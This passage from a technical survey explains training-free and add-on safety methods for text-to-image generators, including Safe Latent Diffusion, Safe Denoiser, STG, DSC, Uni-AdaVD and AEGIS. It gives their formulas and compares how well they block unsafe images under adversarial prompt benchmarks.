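SafePatch transfers its training procedure to other generators rather than a trained patch, so it is a case of *same recipe, refitted*, although the paper calls this transferability. Training a patch takes 25,000 steps by default, and the researchers used two RTX 5090 graphics cards. The prompts, instructions and safe images can presumably be reused for each new generator, which would save the most laborious part of the work, since people had to review the images by hand.

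Unlike a retrained encoder, SafePatch bases its corrections on the developing image as well as the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it lowered the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts from 81% to 6% and that of its violence prompts from 96% to 24%. With ESD, the rates were 21% and 86%. On SneakyPrompt, another adversarial set, Meng and colleagues claim a marked advantage over competing methods, but the success rate was 9% with SafePatch and 3% with Safe Latent Diffusion. A manual check found that the 9% consisted entirely of false positives, but the paper does not report such a check for the competitors. SafePatch's extra network also has to run whenever the generator produces an image, which Meng and colleagues concede may be too slow for some services.

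SPM, a much smaller module from 2024, is an earlier attempt at a portable component. It adds one-dimensional adapters to the U-Net, and its developers claimed that these could be transferred between derivatives of Stable Diffusion without retraining. Like Safe-Control's claim, this is plausible because derivatives keep the layers that the module attaches to and much of what those layers learned.

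SPM provides little protection that could be transferred, though, at least against adversarial prompts. In *TEA*'s tests, it lowered the average attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 only from 92.6% to 82.8%. Ahn and Jung found a similar drop on version 1.5, from 78.0% to 65.3%. They suggest that SPM does poorly because it preserves the original weights, which still contain the unsafe concept. But GLoCE, which also adds modules to a frozen denoiser, lowered the rate to 2.9% in the same comparison, so preserving the weights cannot by itself explain SPM's poor result.

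### What the next generator must share

In each of these cases, the component exchanges vectors with a network that has not been retrained, and it works only if that network still processes the vectors in the same way. The component can load if the dimensions match, but its output may still be meaningless.

| Component | Trained part | What the next generator needs |
|---|---|---|
| HiRM | First block of CLIP's text encoder | The same CLIP encoder |
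| TEA and DES | Every text encoder | The same version of every encoder it uses |
| Safe-Control | Copy of the U-Net's encoding layers | A U-Net of the same shape, probably descended from the same weights |
| SPM | Small adapters in the U-Net | The same layers, probably descended from the same weights |

Before reusing a component, a developer should check which trained weights the new generator shares with the old one. Retrained encoders have been reusable in more generators than denoiser modules have, because developers of new generators have often replaced the denoiser and kept an existing encoder. That advantage will shrink as more developers switch to language models to read the prompt.

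## How can sampling be steered away from unsafe images?

A rule that steers sampling places fewer requirements on a new generator than a retrained encoder or add-on module does, because every diffusion or flow-matching generator makes a prediction at each step, and the rule changes only how the sampler uses that prediction. A written description, a set of unsafe images or a detector can define what counts as unsafe.

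### Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion

A *negative prompt* describes what a picture should not contain. In classifier-free guidance, the prediction for this description takes the place of the one for an empty prompt:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, c_S) + s_g\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_S)\big]$$

Here $c_p$ is the user's encoded prompt, $c_S$ is the encoded unsafe description and $s_g$ is the guidance scale. The sampler still makes two predictions per step, so the change adds no computing time. But it alters every image, even harmless ones, and it uses up the negative prompt, which users want for their own purposes.

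Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, keep the empty prompt and add the unsafe description as a third prediction. Their method, SLD, subtracts a correction $\gamma_t$ inside the guidance formula:

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma_t\big], \qquad \gamma_t = \mu_t\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon(z_t)\big] + s_m \nu_t$$

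The sampler computes the weight $\mu_t$ separately for each coordinate of the latent:

$$\mu_t = \begin{cases} \min\big(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_S)|\big) & \text{if } \epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_S) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(The published formula uses a maximum instead of the minimum here, but the accompanying text describes weights capped at 1.) SLD does not correct a coordinate if the prompt's value exceeds the unsafe value by at least the threshold $\lambda$.

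For the first few steps, the warm-up, SLD applies no correction, so that the picture's composition can form. The momentum term $\nu_t$ strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way. It starts at zero and follows

$$\nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1 - \beta_m)\gamma_t$$

and it already builds up during the warm-up.

As an example, take SLD's medium setting, with $s_S = 1000$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and a guidance scale of 7.5. Suppose the model's prediction in one coordinate is 0.10 for the empty prompt, 0.30 for the user's prompt and 0.35 for the unsafe description. Ordinary guidance would return $0.10 + 7.5 \times 0.20 = 1.60$. The prompt's value minus the unsafe value is −0.05, which is below the threshold $\lambda$, and the weight reaches its cap of 1. Without momentum, the correction is $0.35 - 0.10 = 0.25$ and the new prediction is $0.10 + 7.5 \times (0.20 - 0.25) = -0.275$. If the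 unsafe description had given 0.25 instead, the difference would have been +0.05, which is above the threshold, and the prediction would have stayed at 1.60.

Momentum can increase this correction considerably. The medium setting has ten warm-up steps, $s_m = 0.3$ and $\beta_m = 0.4$. If the three values stayed constant throughout the warm-up, the first correction applied would be about 0.36 instead of 0.25, and the prediction would drop to about −1.1.

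Schramowski and colleagues describe all kinds of harm with a single list of 20 terms, from "hate" to "cruelty". They tested four settings on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | $s_S$ | $\lambda$ | Unsafe images | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | 18% | – |
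| SLD, weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| SLD, medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| SLD, strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| SLD, maximum | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.76 |

The conclusion that negative prompts suppress unsafe content less well than SLD holds only for SLD's two stronger settings. The plain negative prompt suppressed much more than the weak setting and about as much as the medium one. At the weak and medium settings, SLD's advantage is that it changes the picture less. SLD at full weight is similar to negative prompting because the two empty-prompt terms inside the brackets cancel, leaving $\epsilon(z_t) + s_g[\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_S)]$, plus momentum.

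Schramowski and colleagues also tried SLD on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has a different text encoder and a filtered training set. Filtering and SLD together produced less unsafe content than either alone. SLD has no trained weights to transfer, so using it with a new model only requires connecting the same rule to that model, which is simple.

SLD's reliance on one fixed description is a weakness. The prompts in *MMA-Diffusion* contain no explicit unsafe words, and 88% of them succeeded against SLD in later tests. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the fixed description with one that a vision-language model rewrites at ten of the 50 sampling steps. Another option is to steer sampling without a description.

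### Safe Denoiser: steering with unsafe pictures

*Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) uses a collection of images to define what is unsafe. Its method, Safe Denoiser, acts on the clean image that the generator predicts at each step.

A noisy latent could have come from many clean images, and the ideal prediction $\hat{x}$ is their average, weighted by probability. Suppose unsafe images account for a share $w$ of that probability. Then

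$$\hat{x} = (1 - w)\,\hat{x}_{\text{safe}} + w\,\hat{x}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the averages over safe and unsafe images only. Solving for the safe average gives Kim and colleagues' main result:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{safe}} = \hat{x} + \beta^{*}\big(\hat{x} - \hat{x}_{\text{unsafe}}\big), \qquad \beta^{*} = \frac{w}{1 - w}$$

The weight $\beta^{*}$ is the odds that the latent came from an unsafe image. It is 0.25 when the probability $w$ is 20% and 1 when $w$ is 50%, so the push grows as the picture becomes more likely to be unsafe. SLD's weight instead grows with the distance between the prompt's prediction and the unsafe one, although, as Kim and colleagues point out, a large distance suggests a safe picture. In the medium setting this matters only for distances below 0.001, but if the two predictions coincided, SLD would do nothing.

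In practice nobody can compute the exact odds, because that would take a pass through billions of training images at every step. Kim and colleagues estimate the unsafe average from $N$ example images:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{unsafe}} \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} x^{(n)}\, \frac{q_t(z_t \mid x^{(n)})}{\sum_{m} q_t(z_t \mid x^{(m)})}$$

Here $q_t(z_t \mid x^{(n)})$ measures how likely it is that adding noise to image $x^{(n)}$ would produce the current latent. The sampler estimates the odds by averaging these likelihoods and multiplying the result by a constant that the operator tunes. It ignores values below a threshold and stops correcting after the early steps, since a blend of unsafe images disturbs fine detail. The theorem guarantees safe samples only for the exact quantities, and the tests show how far the approximation falls short of that guarantee.

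Given 515 example images that NudeNet had rated as nude, Safe Denoiser alone lowered the attack success rate of MMA-Diffusion prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 96.2% to 63.3%. SAFREE, which cleans the encoded prompt, lowered it to 60.1%, and the two together lowered it to 46.9%. The extra time was 0.02 seconds per image, or 0.07 seconds with 3,000 example images.

On Stable Diffusion 3, attacks succeeded on 24 of 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts (30.4%) without protection, 22 (27.8%) with SAFREE and 16 (20.3%) with Safe Denoiser. This shows that Safe Denoiser works on a flow-matching transformer, but the sample is too small to say how well.

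The gains were also smaller for content other than nudity. On CoPro, the set of unsafe prompts that Liu and colleagues wrote for Latent Guard, adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE lowered the average probability of an inappropriate image from 15.3% to 14.4%, but for illegal activity it rose from 14.4% to 16.1%. Nude images resemble each other more than images of crimes do, so an average of examples probably represents nudity better than it represents crime.

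Example images can be used to steer sampling away from content that the prompt never mentions. Given a prompt for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced the style of Munch's *The Scream*. With four versions of the painting as examples of what to avoid, Safe Denoiser removed the style and kept Barbie. Kim and colleagues show this only in sample pictures and give no measured success rate.

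A developer who moves Safe Denoiser to a generator with a different latent space can reuse the example images but would have to encode them again. The developer would also have to retune the constant and the threshold, because the likelihoods depend on the size and scale of the latent.

*Safety-Guided Flow (SGF)* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) develops the idea further for diffusion and flow models. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) describes SGF as the extension of Safe Denoiser to flow matching. SGF derives the push from the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are. According to its abstract, earlier negative guidance relies on heuristics that do not establish when guidance is necessary.

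### Safe Text embedding Guidance: steering with a detector

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use a detector to judge the picture in progress and change the encoded prompt in response. Their method, STG, begins by estimating the clean image from the predicted noise:

$$\hat{x}(z_t, c) = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon(z_t, c)}{\alpha_t}$$

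where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the proportions of image and noise in the latent. A safety function $g$ gives this estimate a score, which is higher for safer images. STG then computes how a small change in each number of the encoded prompt $c$ would affect the score, and moves the prompt in the direction that raises it:

$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g\big(\hat{x}(z_t, c)\big)$$

The denoiser runs again with the adjusted prompt. The step size $\rho$ sets the strength of the update, and two other settings limit how often it happens.

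For nudity, the safety function $g$ is the negative sum of NudeNet's confidence scores. For violence, it is the negative CLIP score between the image and a phrase about violence. To remove an artist's style, Na and colleagues compare the image's CLIP score for the word "art" with its score for the artist's name. An operator can therefore change the policy by replacing $g$, without modifying the generator.

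Na and colleagues also tried using the same gradient to move the latent directly, a method they call Safe Data Guidance, but it did more damage to harmless pictures than STG. On COCO captions, it raised FID from 23.22 to 26.90, while STG lowered it to 22.00. They argue that a detector's score only roughly tracks the true probability of safety, and that moving the latent directly to improve that score can push it outside the range of pictures the generator would normally make. STG changes the prompt instead, so the result is still a picture the generator would make for some prompt. However, STG did lower the CLIP score, from 31.96 to 31.14.

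On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, 8% of images from unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 were safe. SAFREE raised this to 36%, SLD to 76% and STG to 79%. STG's images also stayed closest to the originals, with a similarity of 0.90 (1 means identical), compared with 0.73 for SAFREE and 0.65 for SLD. A stronger STG setting made 92% of images safe at a similarity of 0.84. However, NudeNet both steered and scored these images, which favours STG. The violence results are a fairer test because CLIP steered the images and GPT-4o scored them. The table gives results for the strongest of three settings on Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts. LCM is a fast generator that needs few steps.

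| Generator | Safe images, unprotected | Safe images, with STG | Similarity to original | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 4% | 77% | 0.80 | 33.80 → 33.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 12% | 68% | 0.57 | 33.44 → 32.93 |
| FLUX | 11% | 70% | 0.60 | 32.67 → 32.00 |
| LCM | 2% | 80% | 0.48 | 30.19 → 29.23 |

The improvement was large on all the generators, which include a U-Net and two diffusion transformers. This is good evidence that the rule works across architectures, although the improvement came with bigger changes to the picture on the transformers than on SDXL.

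STG needs much more memory because computing the gradient requires keeping the intermediate results of the denoiser's run. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a batch of four images took 45.4 GB with STG and 8.2 GB without it. Half-precision arithmetic cut the memory with STG to 22.8 GB with nearly the same safety. At full precision, STG raised the time per batch from 15.8 seconds to between 23.9 and 50.8 seconds, depending on the settings. STG may need too much memory to be practical for a generator several times larger.

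### Decoupled Safety Control

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) starts from the criticism that many of these methods use one unsafe condition (a description, a list of terms or a set of images) for four purposes. The condition defines the target, provides the evidence that the current picture is unsafe, sets the direction of the correction and determines how long it lasts.

SLD can remove harmless content that the user asked for. If a user asks for a swimmer in a race, the predictions for "swimmer" and "nudity" probably change many of the same coordinates, because both involve bare skin and a human figure. Where the two predictions are close, SLD subtracts the whole effect of the unsafe description, including what it shares with the swimmer. A weaker setting would preserve the swimmer but might leave nudity in other images.

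The proposed remedy, DSC, attaches to an existing safeguard and decides afresh at every step whether to add a correction, and of what kind. It begins with two directions that it gets from predictions the safeguard already makes. For SLD these are

$$d^{-} = \epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_S), \qquad d^{+} = \epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t)$$

The term $d^{-}$ captures how the prompt's prediction relates to the unsafe prediction, and $d^{+}$ captures what the prompt adds to an empty prompt. With SAFREE, the cleaned prompt's prediction replaces the unsafe prediction in $d^{-}$ and the original prompt's prediction in $d^{+}$.

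DSC has three *routes*. The suppressive route applies a candidate correction in full, the balanced route first removes the part that would harm the prompt's legitimate content, and the release route adds nothing. For each of the first two, let $g$ be the candidate correction and $h$ the direction to preserve. DSC computes

$$\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(g, d^{-})\big), \qquad \kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(h, d^{+})\big), \qquad \xi = \max\big(0, \cos(g, h)\big)$$

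Three numbers measure the support for the correction ($\pi$), its compatibility with the prompt ($\kappa$) and the overlap between what it would remove and what it should keep ($\xi$). A fourth, $\omega$, averages a map of where in the image or prompt the correction applies. A route is admissible if $\kappa \ge 0.80$, $\xi \le 0.56$ and $\omega \ge 0.08$. DSC picks the admissible route with the highest $\pi$, and if there is none, it releases.

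On the balanced route, the correction becomes

$$g' = g - \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\xi}{0.56}\Big)\,\frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^{2}}\,h$$

when it applies everywhere. For example, let $h = (1, 0)$ and $g = (0.5, 0.866)$, which gives an overlap of 0.5. The formula removes about 89% of the overlapping part and leaves $(0.054, 0.866)$. With an overlap of 0.6, the route would be inadmissible. So DSC adds nothing in the most entangled cases, and safety then depends on the original safeguard, which keeps running.

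DSC scales the correction by a factor that depends on the size of the original safeguard's correction and stays within narrow limits (0.98 to 1.28 for SLD). After 72% of the steps, it gradually reduces the addition by up to 85%.

The table combines these results with those of Kim and colleagues. Both papers test Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same prompts and use the same figures for the unprotected model and the original safeguards.

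| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.59 | 29.10 |
| SLD + SGF | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.83 | 28.13 |
| SLD + DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.68 | 28.65 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 | 30.98 |
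| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.55 | 30.66 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.73 | 30.36 |
| SAFREE + DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 20.95 | 30.36 |

DSC gave the lowest attack success rates with both safeguards. With SAFREE, its lead over SGF on Ring-A-Bell is only two prompts out of 79, but its lead on the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts is far too large to be chance. Five human annotators, who did not know which method had made each image, judged 13.1% of the MMA-Diffusion images unsafe with SAFREE and DSC, compared with 47.9% with SAFREE and SGF. CLIP scores were slightly lower than those of the original safeguards. FID improved with both safeguards, though a better FID does not necessarily mean better images.

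On CoPro, DSC produced a smaller improvement when human annotators judged the images. With DSC, SAFREE's average fell from 15.3% to 8.8% when measured by the automatic classifier, but only from 13.0% to 10.7% when measured by the annotators.

The five stages of DSC also seem to depend heavily on each other. Replacing any single stage with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the MMA-Diffusion rate from 16.7% to between 39% and 49%. Replacing the rules for strength and timing caused the largest rise, which supports the argument for separating those rules from the unsafe condition.

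The only other generator tested was Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and only with SAFREE. There DSC lowered the Ring-A-Bell rate from 27.8% to 3.8% and FID from 22.99 to 17.54, but the CLIP score also fell, from 31.24 to 30.82. DSC added 0.16 seconds per image, measured with SAFREE on an H100 graphics card. These figures are promising, but *Decoupled Safety Control* comes without code and has no results for SDXL or FLUX, or for SLD on any flow-matching generator.

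### From noise to velocity

SLD's formula uses predicted noise, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX predict a velocity. Kim and colleagues note that the two kinds of prediction are equivalent, so a developer can translate the rule without retraining anything. In the simplest kind of flow matching, the relation from the opening section is $\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)u$, where $t$ runs from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise. The latent $z_t$ is the same for every prompt, so it cancels from any difference between two predictions:

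$$\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_S) = (1-t)\big[u(z_t, c_p) - u(z_t, c_S)\big]$$

Without momentum, SLD therefore becomes

$$\bar{u} = u(z_t, \varnothing) + s_g\Big[u(z_t, c_p) - u(z_t, \varnothing) - \mu_t\big(u(z_t, c_S) - u(z_t, \varnothing)\big)\Big]$$

This has the same form as before, but the weight does not carry over unchanged. The condition for correcting a coordinate is now

$$u(z_t, c_p) - u(z_t, c_S) < \frac{\lambda}{1-t}$$

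and the scale $s_S$ shrinks to $s_S(1-t)$. A threshold of 0.01 for noise corresponds to 0.02 for velocity halfway through sampling and to 0.10 at $t = 0.9$. A developer who simply kept 0.01 would leave uncorrected many early coordinates that the original rule corrects. Momentum needs similar care, because it adds up corrections from steps with different values of $t$. The simplest solution is to convert the velocities to noise, apply SLD as published and convert the result back with $u = (\epsilon - z_t)/(1-t)$, skipping the very first step, where $t = 1$ and the division fails.

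Rules that act on the predicted clean image need only two short formulas:

$$\hat{x} = z_t - t\,u, \qquad u' = \frac{z_t - \hat{x}'}{t}$$

The first formula gives the image that Safe Denoiser or STG examines. The second turns a corrected image $\hat{x}'$ back into a velocity for the sampler. Safe Denoiser needs both formulas, but STG needs only the first because it applies its correction through the prompt. Suppose that in one coordinate $t = 0.8$, $z_t = 0.5$ and $u = 0.25$, so the predicted clean value is 0.3. If the unsafe average is 0.7 and the weight is 0.25, Safe Denoiser moves the prediction to $0.3 + 0.25 \times (0.3 - 0.7) = 0.2$, and the new velocity is 0.375.

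### Distilled and few-step generators

Steering is harder in generators that developers have sped up by *distillation*, in which a fast network learns to reproduce the results of a slower one. In guidance distillation, the fast network learns to return the guided prediction in a single run, whereas ordinary guidance combines predictions from two runs. The sampler then has no separate prediction for the empty prompt, so negative prompts and SLD have nothing to act on, and DSC loses its direction $d^{+}$. Readers can check a release's documentation to see whether it works this way.

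The algebra suggests a partial way out. Write the distilled prediction as $u_G(c) = u(\varnothing) + s_g[u(c) - u(\varnothing)]$. If the fast network reproduced this exactly, then SLD at full weight and without momentum would equal

$$u_G(\varnothing) + u_G(c_p) - u_G(c_S)$$

A developer could compute this with three runs of the network. The formula omits the guidance scale because each prediction already includes it, and multiplying by 7.5 again would make the difference far too large. A distilled network is only an approximation, and it may never have learned to handle an empty prompt. The three runs would also triple the denoising work, whereas SLD increases an ordinary generator's denoising work by only half. The calculation has not been tested on a distilled generator.

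Distillation can also reduce the number of steps, which causes different problems. Schramowski and colleagues recommend a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps, so a four-step generator would finish the picture before SLD began. They also advise against a warm-up longer than half the run, which limits it to two steps in a four-step run and leaves hardly any time for momentum to build. Safe Denoiser works early in sampling, which might mean a single step in such a generator. With fewer steps, each one generally moves the latent much further, and fewer remain to correct a mistake.

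Choi and Yoon (2026) report in *VESFlow* that existing methods fail to suppress unsafe content in few-step sampling. They note that most of these methods rely on many small corrections or on changes designed for CLIP's vectors. Their method edits the velocity directly, and they tested it on FLUX and on MeanFlow, another few-step generator. They report that it was the safest of the methods they compared, with image quality close to the unprotected model's.

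Negative prompts may also work in generators that take one to eight steps. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2026) adds them to such generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell, by reversing the sign of the negative prompt's value vectors inside attention.

Na and colleagues' result on LCM shows that an older method can still work on a generator that uses few steps. STG raised LCM's share of safe images from 2% to 80%, the highest of the four generators in the table. STG needs a predicted clean image and a prompt to adjust, both of which a fast generator has, but it doesn't need a separate prediction for an unsafe description. However, LCM's images changed the most, with a similarity of only 0.48 to the originals, and computing the gradient takes time and memory, which is a drawback in a generator whose main attraction is speed.

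## Can the same change to attention work in different architectures?

Besides steering the sampler, a developer who has the generator's code can change its attention layers. Zhou and colleagues argue that the same change can work in different architectures, even though joint attention prevented UCE from being used in FLUX's transformer blocks. The U-Nets, diffusion transformers and autoregressive generators they tested all bring in the prompt through attention, so each computes value vectors from the text that a rule can edit. Their method, Uni-AdaVD, extends the earlier AdaVD on this basis.

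### Why the values and not the keys

Zhou and colleagues edit the values because these supply the content that an attention layer passes on, while the queries and keys only determine how that content is weighted. They showed the difference in FLUX with prompts for a cat and a dog. Swapping the two prompts' keys changed the pictures little, but swapping their values turned the cat into a dog and the dog into a cat. These are a few sample pictures of one pair of animals, so they illustrate the argument more than they prove it.

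Uni-AdaVD avoids UCE's problem with joint attention because it computes its correction during generation, from whatever value vector a layer has just produced.

### How Uni-AdaVD removes a concept

The method first represents the unwanted concept by a single vector, built differently for CLIP and T5 as described earlier. It copies this vector to every position in the text sequence (except CLIP's start token) and passes the copies through the layer's own value matrix. Each value vector $v$ from the user's prompt now has a target vector $\hat{v}$ to compare with, and the layer continues with

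$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{\hat{v}\cdot v}{\hat{v}\cdot\hat{v}}\,\hat{v}, \qquad \delta = \frac{s}{1 + \exp\!\big(-p\,[\cos(\hat{v}, v) - \epsilon_\ell]\big)}$$

At $\delta = 1$ this is the orthogonal projection described earlier. The sigmoid makes $\delta$ depend on how similar the two vectors are. Its threshold $\epsilon_\ell$ can differ between layers, $p$ sets its steepness, and $s$ sets its maximum. The value $p = 100$, used for every model, makes the sigmoid close to a step function. A similarity 0.05 below the threshold gives 0.7% of the maximum, and one 0.05 above gives 99.3%.

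The edit multiplies the part of the vector along the target by $1 - \delta$. The maximum is often greater than 1, so the edit can reverse this part instead of just removing it. For named characters in FLUX, Zhou and colleagues set $s = 5$, so a closely matching vector ends up with four times the original amount of the concept, in the opposite direction. The table gives their settings for named concepts, such as a cartoon character, and diffuse ones, such as nudity.

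| Generator | Value vectors edited | Threshold, named / diffuse | Maximum $s$, named / diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Cross-attention | 0.93 / 0.43 | 2 / 1 |
| ZeroScope (video) | Cross-attention | 0.93 / 0.43 | 2 / 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Joint attention, text part | One per layer | 2 / 1 |
| FLUX | Joint attention, text part, first 19 blocks | One per layer | 5 / 2 |
| CogVideoX (video) | Joint attention, text part | One per layer | 4 / 1 |
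| Switti-AR (autoregressive) | Cross-attention | 0.90 / 0.40 | 1 / 1 |

To erase several concepts at once, the method first converts their target vectors into directions at right angles to each other, so that it does not subtract a shared part twice.

### What the ablations support

An ablation changes one part of a method at a time to see what that part contributes. Zhou and colleagues ran one on FLUX, trying to erase Snoopy by applying the rule to different vectors. In the table, a low CLIP score means Snoopy is gone, and a low FID means pictures of dogs and cats still resemble the original model's.

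| Vectors edited | CLIP score, Snoopy | FID, dog | FID, cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.08 | – | – |
| Text keys | 27.14 | 23.48 | 26.69 |
| Text values | 20.10 | 9.25 | 16.43 |
| Text keys and values | 19.95 | 78.22 | 88.35 |
| Image keys | 24.02 | 29.35 | 46.92 |
| Image values | 23.92 | 161.63 | 203.95 |
| Image keys and values | 26.52 | 94.46 | 120.47 |

Editing only the text values clearly worked best here. Editing the text keys as well gained almost nothing and badly damaged the dogs and cats, and editing the image values ruined the pictures.

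The case for separate layer thresholds is weaker because the comparison includes only one fixed threshold, 0.5. Using it for every layer gave a Snoopy score of 24.99 and an FID for dogs of 34.56, both much worse than with layer thresholds. But 0.5 is an odd choice for a named character, since the researchers use 0.93 for such concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A better fixed value might have closed part of the gap.

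Editing the first six of FLUX's 30 steps was enough to remove Snoopy, while starting after the sixth step did not reliably remove him. Zhou and colleagues therefore stop editing after step six, which also saves computation. For video, they edit the first 40 steps.

All of these ablations concern cartoon characters in FLUX, so they do not establish that text values are also the best place to intervene for nudity or in the other generators.

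### How far "universal" holds

The same basic rule works in different architectures. Uni-AdaVD removed 94% of detected nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 64% on Switti-AR, in addition to the reductions already mentioned for Stable Diffusion 3 (83%) and FLUX (68%). Zhou and colleagues also show it working on PixArt-Σ, a diffusion transformer that receives T5's output through ordinary cross-attention, and on the autoregressive Infinity-2B, but only in sample pictures.

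The settings do not carry over in the same way. For a new transformer, the developer must run prompts with and without the target concept, measure how similar their value vectors are to the target in each layer, and set a threshold between the two groups. In FLUX, the similarities and the gap between the groups varied from block to block. This is a fitting step, although it involves no gradient training. In the terms used earlier, Uni-AdaVD is *same rule, new hooks* on a U-Net and partly *same recipe, refitted* on a diffusion transformer.

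The strength may also need adjusting for each concept. Images from FLUX still showed traces of a pencil-sketch style at $s = 5$, but not at $s = 8$. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, some nudity remained at $s = 1$ and disappeared at $s = 1.5$. An operator would find such cases only by testing.

A more serious limit is that Uni-AdaVD does not edit FLUX's *single-stream* blocks, which process text and image with the same weights. These come after 19 *dual-stream* blocks, which use separate weights for each. Zhou and colleagues leave the single-stream blocks alone because text and image are too tightly mixed there, so the published method could not be applied to a transformer built only from such blocks. It also has recipes for target vectors with CLIP and T5, but none for generators that use a language model to read the prompt. "Universal" is a fair description of the idea of editing text values,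 but it overstates where the current method can be used.

### AEGIS and the heads that carry unsafe meaning

Uni-AdaVD works only when the prompt resembles the unwanted concept in the text's value vectors. Some prompts lead to unsafe pictures even though they lack that resemblance. *AEGIS* uses a test set of such prompts, called VSA, and looks for the point inside the network where they begin to behave like explicit prompts.

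Every attention layer consists of several smaller attention calculations, called *heads*, that run in parallel. The layer's output is the sum of their contributions, $\sum_m v_m$, so each head can be examined separately. The procedure runs a reference prompt, "A photo of a nude person", and records each head's contribution. It then runs 60 unsafe and 60 harmless prompts and measures how similar each head's contribution is to the reference at each step, using cosine similarity. A Lasso model, a classifier trained to use as few inputs as possible, learns to use these similarities to distinguish unsafe prompts from harmless ones. The procedure selects the heads this classifier relies on most as the ones to control.

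For violence in Stable Diffusion 1.4, about 10% of attention heads accounted for nearly 70% of the Lasso's total weight. As a check, the researchers took the 100 strongest responses of the top five heads on a mixture of harmless and VSA prompts. For violence, 96 of these responses came from unsafe pictures, and for nudity all 100 did. With five random heads, the counts were 19 for violence and 9 for nudity.

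During generation, AEGIS pushes each selected head's contribution away from the reference contribution $a_m$:

$$v_m' = v_m - \alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v_m\rVert\,\frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}, \qquad \omega = \min\!\Big(1, \max\!\Big(0, \frac{\cos(v_m, a_m)}{\beta}\Big)\Big)$$

The gate $\omega$ is meant to correct borderline pictures gently and unsafe ones forcefully, but with the published setting of $\beta = 0.01$ it is fully open once the similarity reaches 0.01, which leaves hardly any gentle range. The correction is also very strong. For nudity, $\alpha$ is 6, so a contribution of length 1 with a similarity of 0.5 goes from 0.5 along the reference direction to −5.5. Harmless pictures can stay intact only if the selected heads seldom respond to them. That seems to be the case, as FID on COCO captions moved only from 68.58 to 68.99 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When the researchers steered randomly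 chosen heads instead, almost no attack succeeded, but FID rose to 260, which means the model had stopped producing usable pictures.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS lowered the attack success rate for nudity from 45% to 2% on I2P and from 98% to 3% on VSA. For FLUX.1-dev, the researchers had to find the critical heads again, and the results were weaker.

| FLUX.1-dev, nudity | Unprotected | Negative prompt | AEGIS |
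|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 37.00% | 16.42% | 13.43% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 39.00% | 16.42% | 7.46% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 86.32% | 68.66% | 47.76% |
| VSA | 85.39% | 67.16% | 39.70% |
| FID on COCO | 67.49 | 85.53 | 67.56 |

These percentages seem to come from small samples. Nearly all the figures for protected models match whole numbers of images out of 67, while 86.32% matches 82 out of 95, so the columns probably do not cover the same prompts. If the I2P figures for protected models are out of 67, AEGIS produced 9 unsafe images and a plain negative prompt produced 11. AEGIS's advantage is clearer on the other three sets and in image quality, which the negative prompt damages.

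On Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts, the paper reports a drop from 86.32% to 12.34%, compared with 15.32% for negative prompting. The 86.32% may be a copying error, because it is identical to the starting figure for nudity and no whole number of the 235 violence prompts gives that percentage.

AEGIS also casts doubt on intervening only in the first few steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, VSA prompts resembled harmless ones early in sampling and approached the unsafe reference only in the middle steps. If FLUX behaves similarly, a control that stops after step six could miss some of these prompts.

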